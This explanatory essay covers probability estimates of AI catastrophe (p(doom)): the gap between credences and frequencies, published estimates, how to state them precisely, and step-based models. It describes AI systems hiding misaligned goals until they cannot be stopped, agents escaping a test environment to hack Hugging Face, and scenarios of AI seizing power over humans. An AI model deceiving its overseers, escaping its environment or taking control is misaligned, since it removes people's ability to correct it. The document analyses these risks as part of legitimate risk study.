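# Probability estimates of AI catastrophe: how to use them, and whether hope can coexist with them

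## What a probability of AI catastrophe is

A probability of AI catastrophe, also called p(doom), is a number for how likely someone thinks it is that artificial intelligence will do permanent, worldwide harm, by killing everyone or by leaving humanity with no control over its own future. Researchers, company heads and bloggers have published estimates ranging from about zero to above 99%. People who vote on AI, regulate it or work on it may have to decide how to interpret these estimates. So may people who wonder whether they can still hope for a good outcome. On the standard account, hoping for an outcome means wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain.

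### Credence and frequency

Some probabilities come from counting. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, and could test his estimate against the next year's records.

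Most everyday probabilities are not based on such a count. A woman may be 90% sure that she locked her front door. The door is either locked or it isn't, and the 90% measures only her confidence. Philosophers call this a credence, which is how strongly a person believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be read roughly as a betting rate, so at 0.9 she should be willing to risk up to nine pounds to win one. People can also have credences about events that can happen only once. A diplomat may put 17% on a ceasefire in a particular war by Christmas. She can't get that number by counting past outcomes of the same war, although other wars may have informed her guess.

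A p(doom) is a credence, like the diplomat's. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that the public hears it as a fact about the world, like Graunt's figures, when a credence only has to be consistent with the speaker's other beliefs. Consistency does rule out some combinations of estimates. Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a person who gives 20% to extinction cannot give 10% to existential catastrophe. But consistency can't decide between one person's 2% and another's 95% if each fits that person's other beliefs.

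Others usually check a person's credence against that person's track record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. The diplomat's 17% deserves more trust if she has said 17% hundreds of times and the events happened about 17% of the time. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate a probability. Graunt's was children born in London. For AI catastrophe, one could pick "new technologies" or "species that met a cleverer species", which would give very different answers.

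A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance otherwise. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then half of 40%, or 20%. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5.

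### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe and others do not

The main argument for worry is about control. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing out its goals, and it can behave well for reasons they never intended. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines an AI trained to bake cakes that has come to want a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this want fairly well, but some useless crystal satisfies it better. If the AI is clever enough to know that people would switch it off for making crystals, it bakes cakes until nobody can stop it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York's city council in October 2026 that developers do not know how to keep models from setting their own goals and lack the safeguards to keep them from pursuing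 those goals, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The fear grows if AI starts improving AI faster than people can check the results. Paul Christiano, once OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making an AI's goals match the ones its makers intend), expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without much better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him and lists another route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

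Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks this is badly wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun said that the agents had done what people asked of them and had got out because engineers built the test environment badly, an ordinary and preventable fault. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that AI is a set of tools no different in kind from those of earlier technological revolutions, and that it still reasons poorly. The remark about reasoning is the weakest support for his view, since it has to be checked again with every new model.

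Other people accept much of the worry and still think survival more likely than not. Alexander, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%, expects AIs as able as the greatest human scientists, and more or less cooperative, to arrive before any AI that could kill everyone on its own. The earlier AIs could help solve alignment or prepare defences. The pessimists he argues with reply that some of these AIs may already have the cake-baker's flaw and be hiding it, so their solution to alignment would look convincing and fail. Much of the disagreement between estimates of 33% and 90% is about whether people could detect this.

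### From a forum comment to the front page

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and the risks of AI. In it, the programmer Tim Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that some of them wanted attention. He was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, not about AI in particular. For more than a decade afterwards, the term remained shorthand, and partly a joke, among the forum's regulars and some AI researchers.

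The term P(doom) spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for months. Two years later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described it as a term that both critics and optimists use.

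The general public mostly learned of such probabilities in one week of September 2026. On September 8 Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His post did not include a probability, but less than an hour and a half later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, another team lead at the company, wrote that more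 senior employees were generally more concerned.

Coxon's thread had 110 million views by the next day and, according to Forlini (2026), more than 150 million the day after. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, wrongly attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and changed the date. In a second post, reprinted by HuffPost Greece (2026) in *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low but was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the word doom is "kind of silly".

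### How far apart the estimates are

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people mean only extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. The six estimates below show how much the meaning varies. Paul Christiano's and Dan Hendrycks's come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of dated quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

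| Person | Date | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), undefined | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Zeteo |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), undefined | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
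| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | more than 80% | p(doom), undefined | If Anyone Builds It |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | March 2023 | more than 90%, as Alexander understood him | human extinction | Astral Codex Ten |

These people's estimates differ partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Christiano's 46% looks alarming next to Hubinger's 10%, but Christiano gave only a 20% chance that most humans would die within the same ten years. The rest of his 46% is mostly futures in which people survive but their future is permanently worse.

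One person can also give more than one estimate. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his had been about 20% two years earlier. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%. His usual estimate of 10–20% is lower because it takes into account the opinions of colleagues who worry less, so he can sincerely hold both.

Yudkowsky's probability is the hardest to determine. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, nominally as a joke, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk nonprofit he co-founded, had a new strategy of "death with dignity". The percentages attributed to him tend to come from other people. Alexander wrote that he "seems to think" the probability is above 90%, and the Cosmos Institute essay puts his estimate at 95–100%. Hinton has credited him with 99.999%,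 but the website for Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that figure as an insane degree of confidence. The book's title is a conditional claim, so a reader could accept it completely and still think there is a fair chance that nobody will build superintelligence.

At the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, and the investor Marc Andreessen has said zero. The people on such lists are not a representative sample, since they are included because they are well known and willing to name a figure. Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of that problem, and their mean answer is about 14%, according to the Cosmos Institute essay.

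### What people use the number for

A probability of AI catastrophe is mostly a summary of a belief, often a loosely held one. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. Hinton gave CNN his estimate of 10–20%, but said in the same interview that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling. Even so, a listener can quickly learn from the figure that Hinton's view is far from LeCun's and quite close to Hubinger's.

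A looser summary is harder to defend once someone uses it in a calculation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers sits on the scientific advisory panel of a new institute that recruits mathematicians to AI safety. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it: if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion). This calculation uses only the *change* in probability that the work produces, so it doesn't require an estimate of p(doom). The Cosmos Institute essay objects that people treat the inputs to such calculations as casual shorthand when challenged, but as serious quantities when allocating money. The objection is weaker when the conclusion would survive a large error. If Gowers is wrong by a factor of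 a hundred, the answer is still about eighty thousand lives, which would justify the time of a few mathematicians. A funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has much less room for error, and the essay points out that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, did use subjective probabilities to weigh AI against global health.

People also use the number as a warning, sometimes without intending to. Axios suggests imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside an AI lab, 10% may be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most people outside hear a warning, as the passengers would. Yudkowsky and Soares think alarm is justified, and that even 5% would be far more than enough to justify shutting the field down. LeCun thinks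 such talk is itself harmful, and says it has made some high school students depressed.

A warning can also change the risk it describes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe, which would make a high estimate partly self-defeating. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a high estimate could have the opposite effect. Someone may give one because they think the world *could* stop the catastrophe but won't, and listeners who take this to mean that nothing can be done may stop trying.

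## Saying exactly what the number refers to

Evan Hubinger's estimate was more precise than most. His reply to Coxon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), named both an outcome and a deadline. But he didn't say whether his "more than 10%" assumed that someone would build superintelligence by then, or what he expected governments and AI companies to do about the danger.

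An estimate that other people can use has to state four things. The outcome is the event, such as extinction or AI takeover. The deadline is the date by which it would happen. The condition is anything the speaker takes for granted, such as rapid progress or someone building human-level AI. The assumed response is what people do about the danger, which might be nothing new or the amount of regulation and safety work the speaker expects. The response is logically another condition, but it is easy to forget and can change the estimate a lot.

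Suppose Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build human-level AI by 2040. If someone does, she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI takes over. If AI takes over, she thinks there is a 50% chance that humans go extinct.

| Question | Calculation | Maria's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If someone builds human-level AI by 2040, will it take over? | 20% | 20% |
| Will someone build human-level AI by 2040, and will it take over? | 60% × 20% | 12% |
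| Will all that happen, and will humans go extinct as a result? | 60% × 20% × 50% | 6% |

A journalist could quote any of these numbers as Maria's p(doom). Someone who heard 20% on Monday and 6% on Tuesday might think she had become much less worried, when she had only answered a different question.

Even the 12% needs care. The 2040 deadline is for building the AI, and the takeover could come years later, so Maria may put the chance of a takeover *by* 2040 well below 12%. Her chance that AI *ever* takes over is probably above 12%, because somebody might build human-level AI in 2045. (Multiplying a longer chain of stages brings errors of its own.)

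### The outcome

"Doom" is the vaguest part of p(doom). *Taboo P(doom)*, a forum post, describes two hypothetical people who give the same figure. One expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. They would probably want governments to do quite different things.

The causes an estimate counts can matter as much as the outcome it describes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay contest entry, estimates the chance of existential catastrophe if someone builds AGI (roughly, human-level AI) by 2070. Its estimate is about 6% counting only loss of control over the AI, and about 12% counting every AGI-related cause, including other dangers that AI makes worse.

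Lists of estimates usually leave out exactly what each number refers to. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list twelve well-known people's figures, while acknowledging that many gave no time frame and that their definitions differ. Surveys avoid some of this problem by asking everyone the same question, though the answers change with its wording.

Replacing "doom" with "existential catastrophe" still leaves an estimate ambiguous. Greaves (2023) works through the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Defining the term as extinction alone is too narrow, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be about as bad. It is also too broad, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only *premature* extinction should count. Greaves also allows that human extinction need not be a catastrophe if equally intelligent and sentient beings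 replace us, although most people who give estimates count any human extinction.

A definition based on how much of the future's value is actually lost has a different drawback. If a dictator used AI to seize the whole world, people living just afterwards could not be sure whether this was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might fall. An estimate of takeover or extinction is easier to interpret because people could at least roughly agree on whether the event had occurred.

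### The deadline

Estimates with different deadlines are not directly comparable, but there is a standard way to convert them if the risk is the same every year. For example, a 10% risk per decade means a 90% chance of getting through the decade. The chance of getting through each year is then the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%.

The same method works for longer periods. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, or 7.4 decades. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Adding 10% for each decade would give 74%, which is too high because the 10% risk in each decade applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. In general, a probability p over T years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T) over t years.

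A small change in wording can change an estimate a lot. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary at the top has "this decade". Hubinger's deadline was September 2036, and "this decade" ends with 2029. A 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2029 would, at the same yearly rate, mean about a 27% chance by September 2036.

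The yearly rate probably isn't constant for AI, though. AI cannot take over until somebody builds a system capable of it, and the danger may be greatest in the first few years after that, when nobody understands such systems well. If humanity gets through those years with AIs it can trust, the risk might fall almost to zero. So someone who expects superintelligence soon could consistently give 10% for the next decade and 11% for the period to 2100. Someone who expects current methods to stall, and a dangerous new method to appear around 2050, could give 1% and 40% for the same periods.

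Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026). A steady 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that if no such loss happens in the first year, the risk averages nearly 6% a year over the next two.

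### Christiano's estimates, 2023 to 2026

Christiano has answered several versions of the question. In 2023, after people misread figures he had given on a podcast, he published a breakdown, which Young (2023) reprints in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
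| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other, such as permanent dystopia or collective madness |

Christiano defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. His three totals can't be added together because the outcomes overlap. The 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people is included in all three. By his estimates, most people survive about half of takeovers, and nearly half of mass deaths happen without a takeover. One reader commented that they had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%, but he had given estimates near both, for different outcomes.

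None of these deadlines is a calendar date, because the ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI. Converting them to dates requires Christiano's view of when that will happen. Also in 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If he meant the same kind of AI in both places, and the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives, the chance of an irreversibly damaged future by 2040 is between about 7% and 18%. The lower figure is 15% × 46%, which counts only AI built by 2030, since that AI would have had its full ten years by 2040. The upper figure is 40% × 46%, which counts all AI built by 2040 as if it had already had its full ten years. Christiano could therefore have given 46% for the ten years after powerful AI is built, or 10% for the years up to 2040, without contradicting himself.

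A commenter on Young's post objected to the word "irreversibly", arguing that a dreadful future could still recover. An immortal dictator, for example, might rule for thousands of years and then mellow. Greaves's point about the fallen regime also applies here, because much of the 15% in the last row depends on things that nobody could check until long afterwards.

In the first of the 2026 Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto that November, Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He said no model or reference class could supply a probability, so any number would be subjective. He thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers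 built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the actual risk was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

Christiano's recent 50% estimate looks much like his 2023 view, though the conditions are not identical. His 22% estimate from 2023 already allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, and when a reader asked that year about a world with no such efforts, he said about 50%. Comparing the recent 50% with the 22% therefore overstates how much his view has changed. The bigger change is in how soon he expects the danger. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

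In the same interview he called the risk over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. This may not be a change from September's 4%, since 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large).

Not every news report kept the condition on the coin flip. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) kept it and added that Christiano expects a much lower probability. Head Topics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* reported a coin-flip chance of takeover within three years, despite current policy efforts. It dropped the condition, added a deadline from a different sentence of his, and reversed his assumption about the response.

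### Should people stop using the term?

Because of problems like these, the writer Isaac King (2024) argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people worried about AI should give up the term. He lists some of the things it can mean: that AI kills us within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years, shortly after someone builds AGI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it to mean that AI ever kills us.

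King also objects that p(doom) is unpersuasive. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, so attaching one to a strange claim makes both easy to dismiss, and using the term now marks the speaker as a member of one group. He recommends specifying the event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and saying something like "it's risky" to everyone else.

The best reply, from the commenter Vladimir Nesov, supports him with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power. Bob, who thinks she means extinction, is baffled and says his own is 5%. Yet Bob thinks a loss of power is 95% likely and considers it acceptable in exchange for AI. They appear to disagree about the facts, though they nearly agree, and they never discover that they disagree about whether losing power would be acceptable. Christiano also replied, saying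 that "existential risk" in its technical sense tends to confuse people and that it is usually better to talk directly about human extinction or AI takeover.

Another commenter doubted King's advice to say "it's risky", since the obvious reply is that all technologies are risky and we are still here. The commenter saw no way to answer that without probabilities and expected values. King replied that the other person would then be the one who had brought up probability. This is a fair point about tactics, but the person warning about AI would still need an estimate ready. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for the term, as a way to get people to ask why someone believes such a thing, and concedes that people use the term to mean different things.

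King is right that the bare term misleads people, but a sentence saying what the number refers to removes most of the ambiguity, so his objection is much weaker against a fully stated estimate. Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom) and, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, would instead ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Answering that question requires them to state the response they are assuming, which is the hardest of the four things to specify.

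### The missing baseline

Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth, without predicting what any human will do. If someone then proposes a mission to deflect the asteroid, astronomers can compare the risk with the mission to that baseline. AI has no such baseline, because if people did nothing there would be no AI and no risk from it. Any estimate of the risk from AI has to include a guess about how people will build it and how careful they will be.

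When asked in 2023 how likely an AI takeover would be in a world that made no effort to avoid one, Christiano said about 50%, and perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely, but he doubted that the question was fully coherent. It is hard to say what "no effort" would rule out. For example, a company that stops its AI from deceiving customers only because they won't pay for an AI that lies has also done something to prevent a takeover.

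An argument can become circular when it cites an estimate without its baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe because she expects governments to license and inspect the most powerful AI systems, and a legislator cites her 5% as proof that licensing is unnecessary. If he wins the vote, her estimate no longer applies, and she might now say 20%. A campaigner could make the opposite mistake by citing a 40% estimate for a world with no safeguards at all to show how much a new law would achieve, when existing laws and company policies have already removed part of that risk. In both cases the useful figures are the probabilities with and without the proposed law, assuming everything else is as the forecaster expects.

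In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at about one in six. He specified that this estimate assumes humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risk. With business as usual, he thought the risk would be about one in three.

Ord also points out that an estimate can fall because the danger has shrunk or because it was always smaller than people thought. Both have happened with climate change. People have cut their greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and scientists have found evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared. If estimates of AI catastrophe fell from 20% to 10% because of safety work, abandoning that work on the grounds that the risk was now "only" 10% could push the risk back up.

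## Building an estimate from its parts

An estimate can state its outcome, deadline, condition and assumed response and still be a gut feeling. People who want something better often split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Maria got her 6% this way (60% × 20% × 50%).

The multiplication only works if each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

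P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

So Maria's 50% has to be her probability of extinction assuming AI has already taken over. If she used her present-day probability of extinction instead, she would count her doubts about the first two steps twice.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that by 2070 people lose control of power-seeking AI systems, causing an existential catastrophe. He was concerned with what he called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or business strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

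The table gives his probability for each step, and what happens if every probability is ten percentage points higher (capped at 100%) or lower.

| Step (by 2070, given the earlier steps) | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
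| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third step. Developers pick systems that do well on tests but don't directly control what those systems want, so he expected fully aligned ones to be very hard to make. But a system with slightly wrong goals might never seek power if people limit its abilities and watch it closely, and tests would probably expose many that did. At the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every company and country would heed them. He gave the fifth step only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is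 far short of humanity losing control of its future.

Nobody can judge these probabilities to within ten points, and raising every step by ten points gives a total nearly eight times as high as lowering every step by ten. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but someone who is too gloomy about AI companies will probably be too gloomy at several steps at once. An error of a given size also matters more when the step's probability is low. Adding ten points to the third step alone raises the total to 6.4%, while adding ten to the second raises it only to 5.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

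In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His earlier total of about 5%, with 65% for the first step, implied a risk of about 8% once APS systems existed (5.1% divided by 65%). When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk suggested. If the 65% stays the same, a total above 10% implies a risk of more than 15% once such systems exist.

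This is an odd reason to change an estimate, since it isn't a new fact about AI. Carlsmith considered the objection that someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel sure of a crash once they are on the plane, but shouldn't believe it now. He decided to trust his future self anyway, who will have seen the systems. He also allowed that he may have picked up worrying evidence since making the 5% estimate, or that the estimate was wrong. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, this time with no deadline.

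Anyone who thinks the first two steps have already happened can set both to 100%. Carlsmith's other four probabilities then multiply to about 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's method may also have made his 5% too low. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to conclude that the outcome is very unlikely.

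The standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 75%. Silver may well have been right in August that the nomination was unlikely, but he was wrong to give a candidate who had already won four stages the same odds at the fifth as a candidate who had won none.

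When the steps to a catastrophe tend to happen together, multiplying their separate probabilities can give an estimate that is much too low. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, independently of the others, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But all three steps happen 72.9% of the time if control is hard and 0.1% of the time if it is easy, which averages to 36.5%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance, and once both have happened, the third has an 89% chance. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is 36.5%.

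Steps can also make each other less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a terrible AI accident and, ignoring the accident, a 50% chance that people lose control of AI. If the accident would frighten governments into acting, the chance of losing control after it might be only 20%. The chance of both is then 10%, not the 25% you get by multiplying the two original figures. Carlsmith thought this sort of correction quite plausible, and pointed out that nuclear accidents had led countries like the US to use less nuclear power.

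Suppose instead that each of the three steps is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance, independently of the others. The average risk is still 12.5%, but half of the possible combinations put the risk below 1%, and one in eight puts it at 73%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages like this mislead people. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is under 3%. That may describe the uncertainty well, but a person who can't tell which combination is real should still be 12.5% confident of catastrophe in this example. Because most combinations put the risk below that average, learning more would probably lower their estimate.

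Arbital lists other causes of the fallacy. Some stages turn out to be optional, as when Trump won enough delegates that there was no fight at the party convention. Carlsmith's steps have the same weakness, because somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. He thought he would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. People also avoid probabilities near 100%. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, the total is 60%, but a cautious person who gives each one 85% gets 20%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also always lower the total by adding another step.

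Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also claims that it gives systematically low answers, though its author is only 75% confident of being largely right. Yudkowsky's conclusion seems too strong, because the multiplication rule is correct and some outcomes do need many things to happen. Silver's forecast is famous because Trump won. Multiplying stages would also have given low odds to the Republicans who lost, and those odds would have been about right.

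Carlsmith cut the steps to three to check whether their number had distorted his answer. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 4.6%, close to his six-step estimate. The match is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since he had been thinking in six steps for a long time and tried to keep the versions consistent.

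### Many routes to disaster

Someone can also list the different ways a catastrophe might happen and combine their probabilities. This tends to inflate the total, because people avoid saying 0.1% just as they avoid saying 95%. If ten independent routes are each given a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is under 10%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* names this problem in its title ("disjunctive" means that any one of several things is enough).

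In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, who. They tell a story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots outcompete people, machines take over the farmland, and people starve |
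| States | Automated drone fleets turn border clashes into a global war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses killing everyone in a simulated world, then does it |
| AI itself | AI systems seize power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use them as raw material |

Any such event fits at least one row, and an event that fits several counts only in the first. For example, a war that states start and AI systems finish counts under states. The five probabilities can therefore be added, so 5% for each makes 25%. Without the first-match rule, the same scenario could appear in several rows, and if all five figures described the same scenarios, the total would be 5%.

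Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They wrote their stories to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?", so the stories only have to be possible. Each one is a long chain of events. In the last, a social media AI has to start caring about its own survival, a robot has to bribe an employee to steal a more capable AI, and the humans who side with the AIs have to win a world war. It almost certainly won't happen like that, but doubting the story should barely lower the probability of the row, which includes every other way that AI systems might deliberately kill everyone.

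Critch and Tsimerman's classification overlaps only partly with Carlsmith's model. Carlsmith left out people using AI to do harm, so his model excludes most of the middle three rows. But he counted futures in which humans survive without power, while Critch and Tsimerman count only killing. Adding his 5% to someone's figures for the other rows would combine estimates of two different outcomes.

Critch and Tsimerman also point out that survival requires preventing all five kinds of event. This is true by definition, but it's easy to conclude too much from it. Multiplying an 80% chance of success at each of five separate tasks gives a 33% chance of succeeding at all of them, and so a 67% chance of catastrophe. At 95% each, the chance of catastrophe is only 23%. Multiplying like this can go wrong for the same reasons as in the multiple-stage estimate of Trump's nomination, because success at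 one task may help with the others. A worldwide agreement not to build the most dangerous systems, for example, would make most of these events less likely at once.

### Growiec and Prettner's four components

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner combine steps and routes in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), where they also work out how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. Their model has four probabilities:

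- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned when it takes over.
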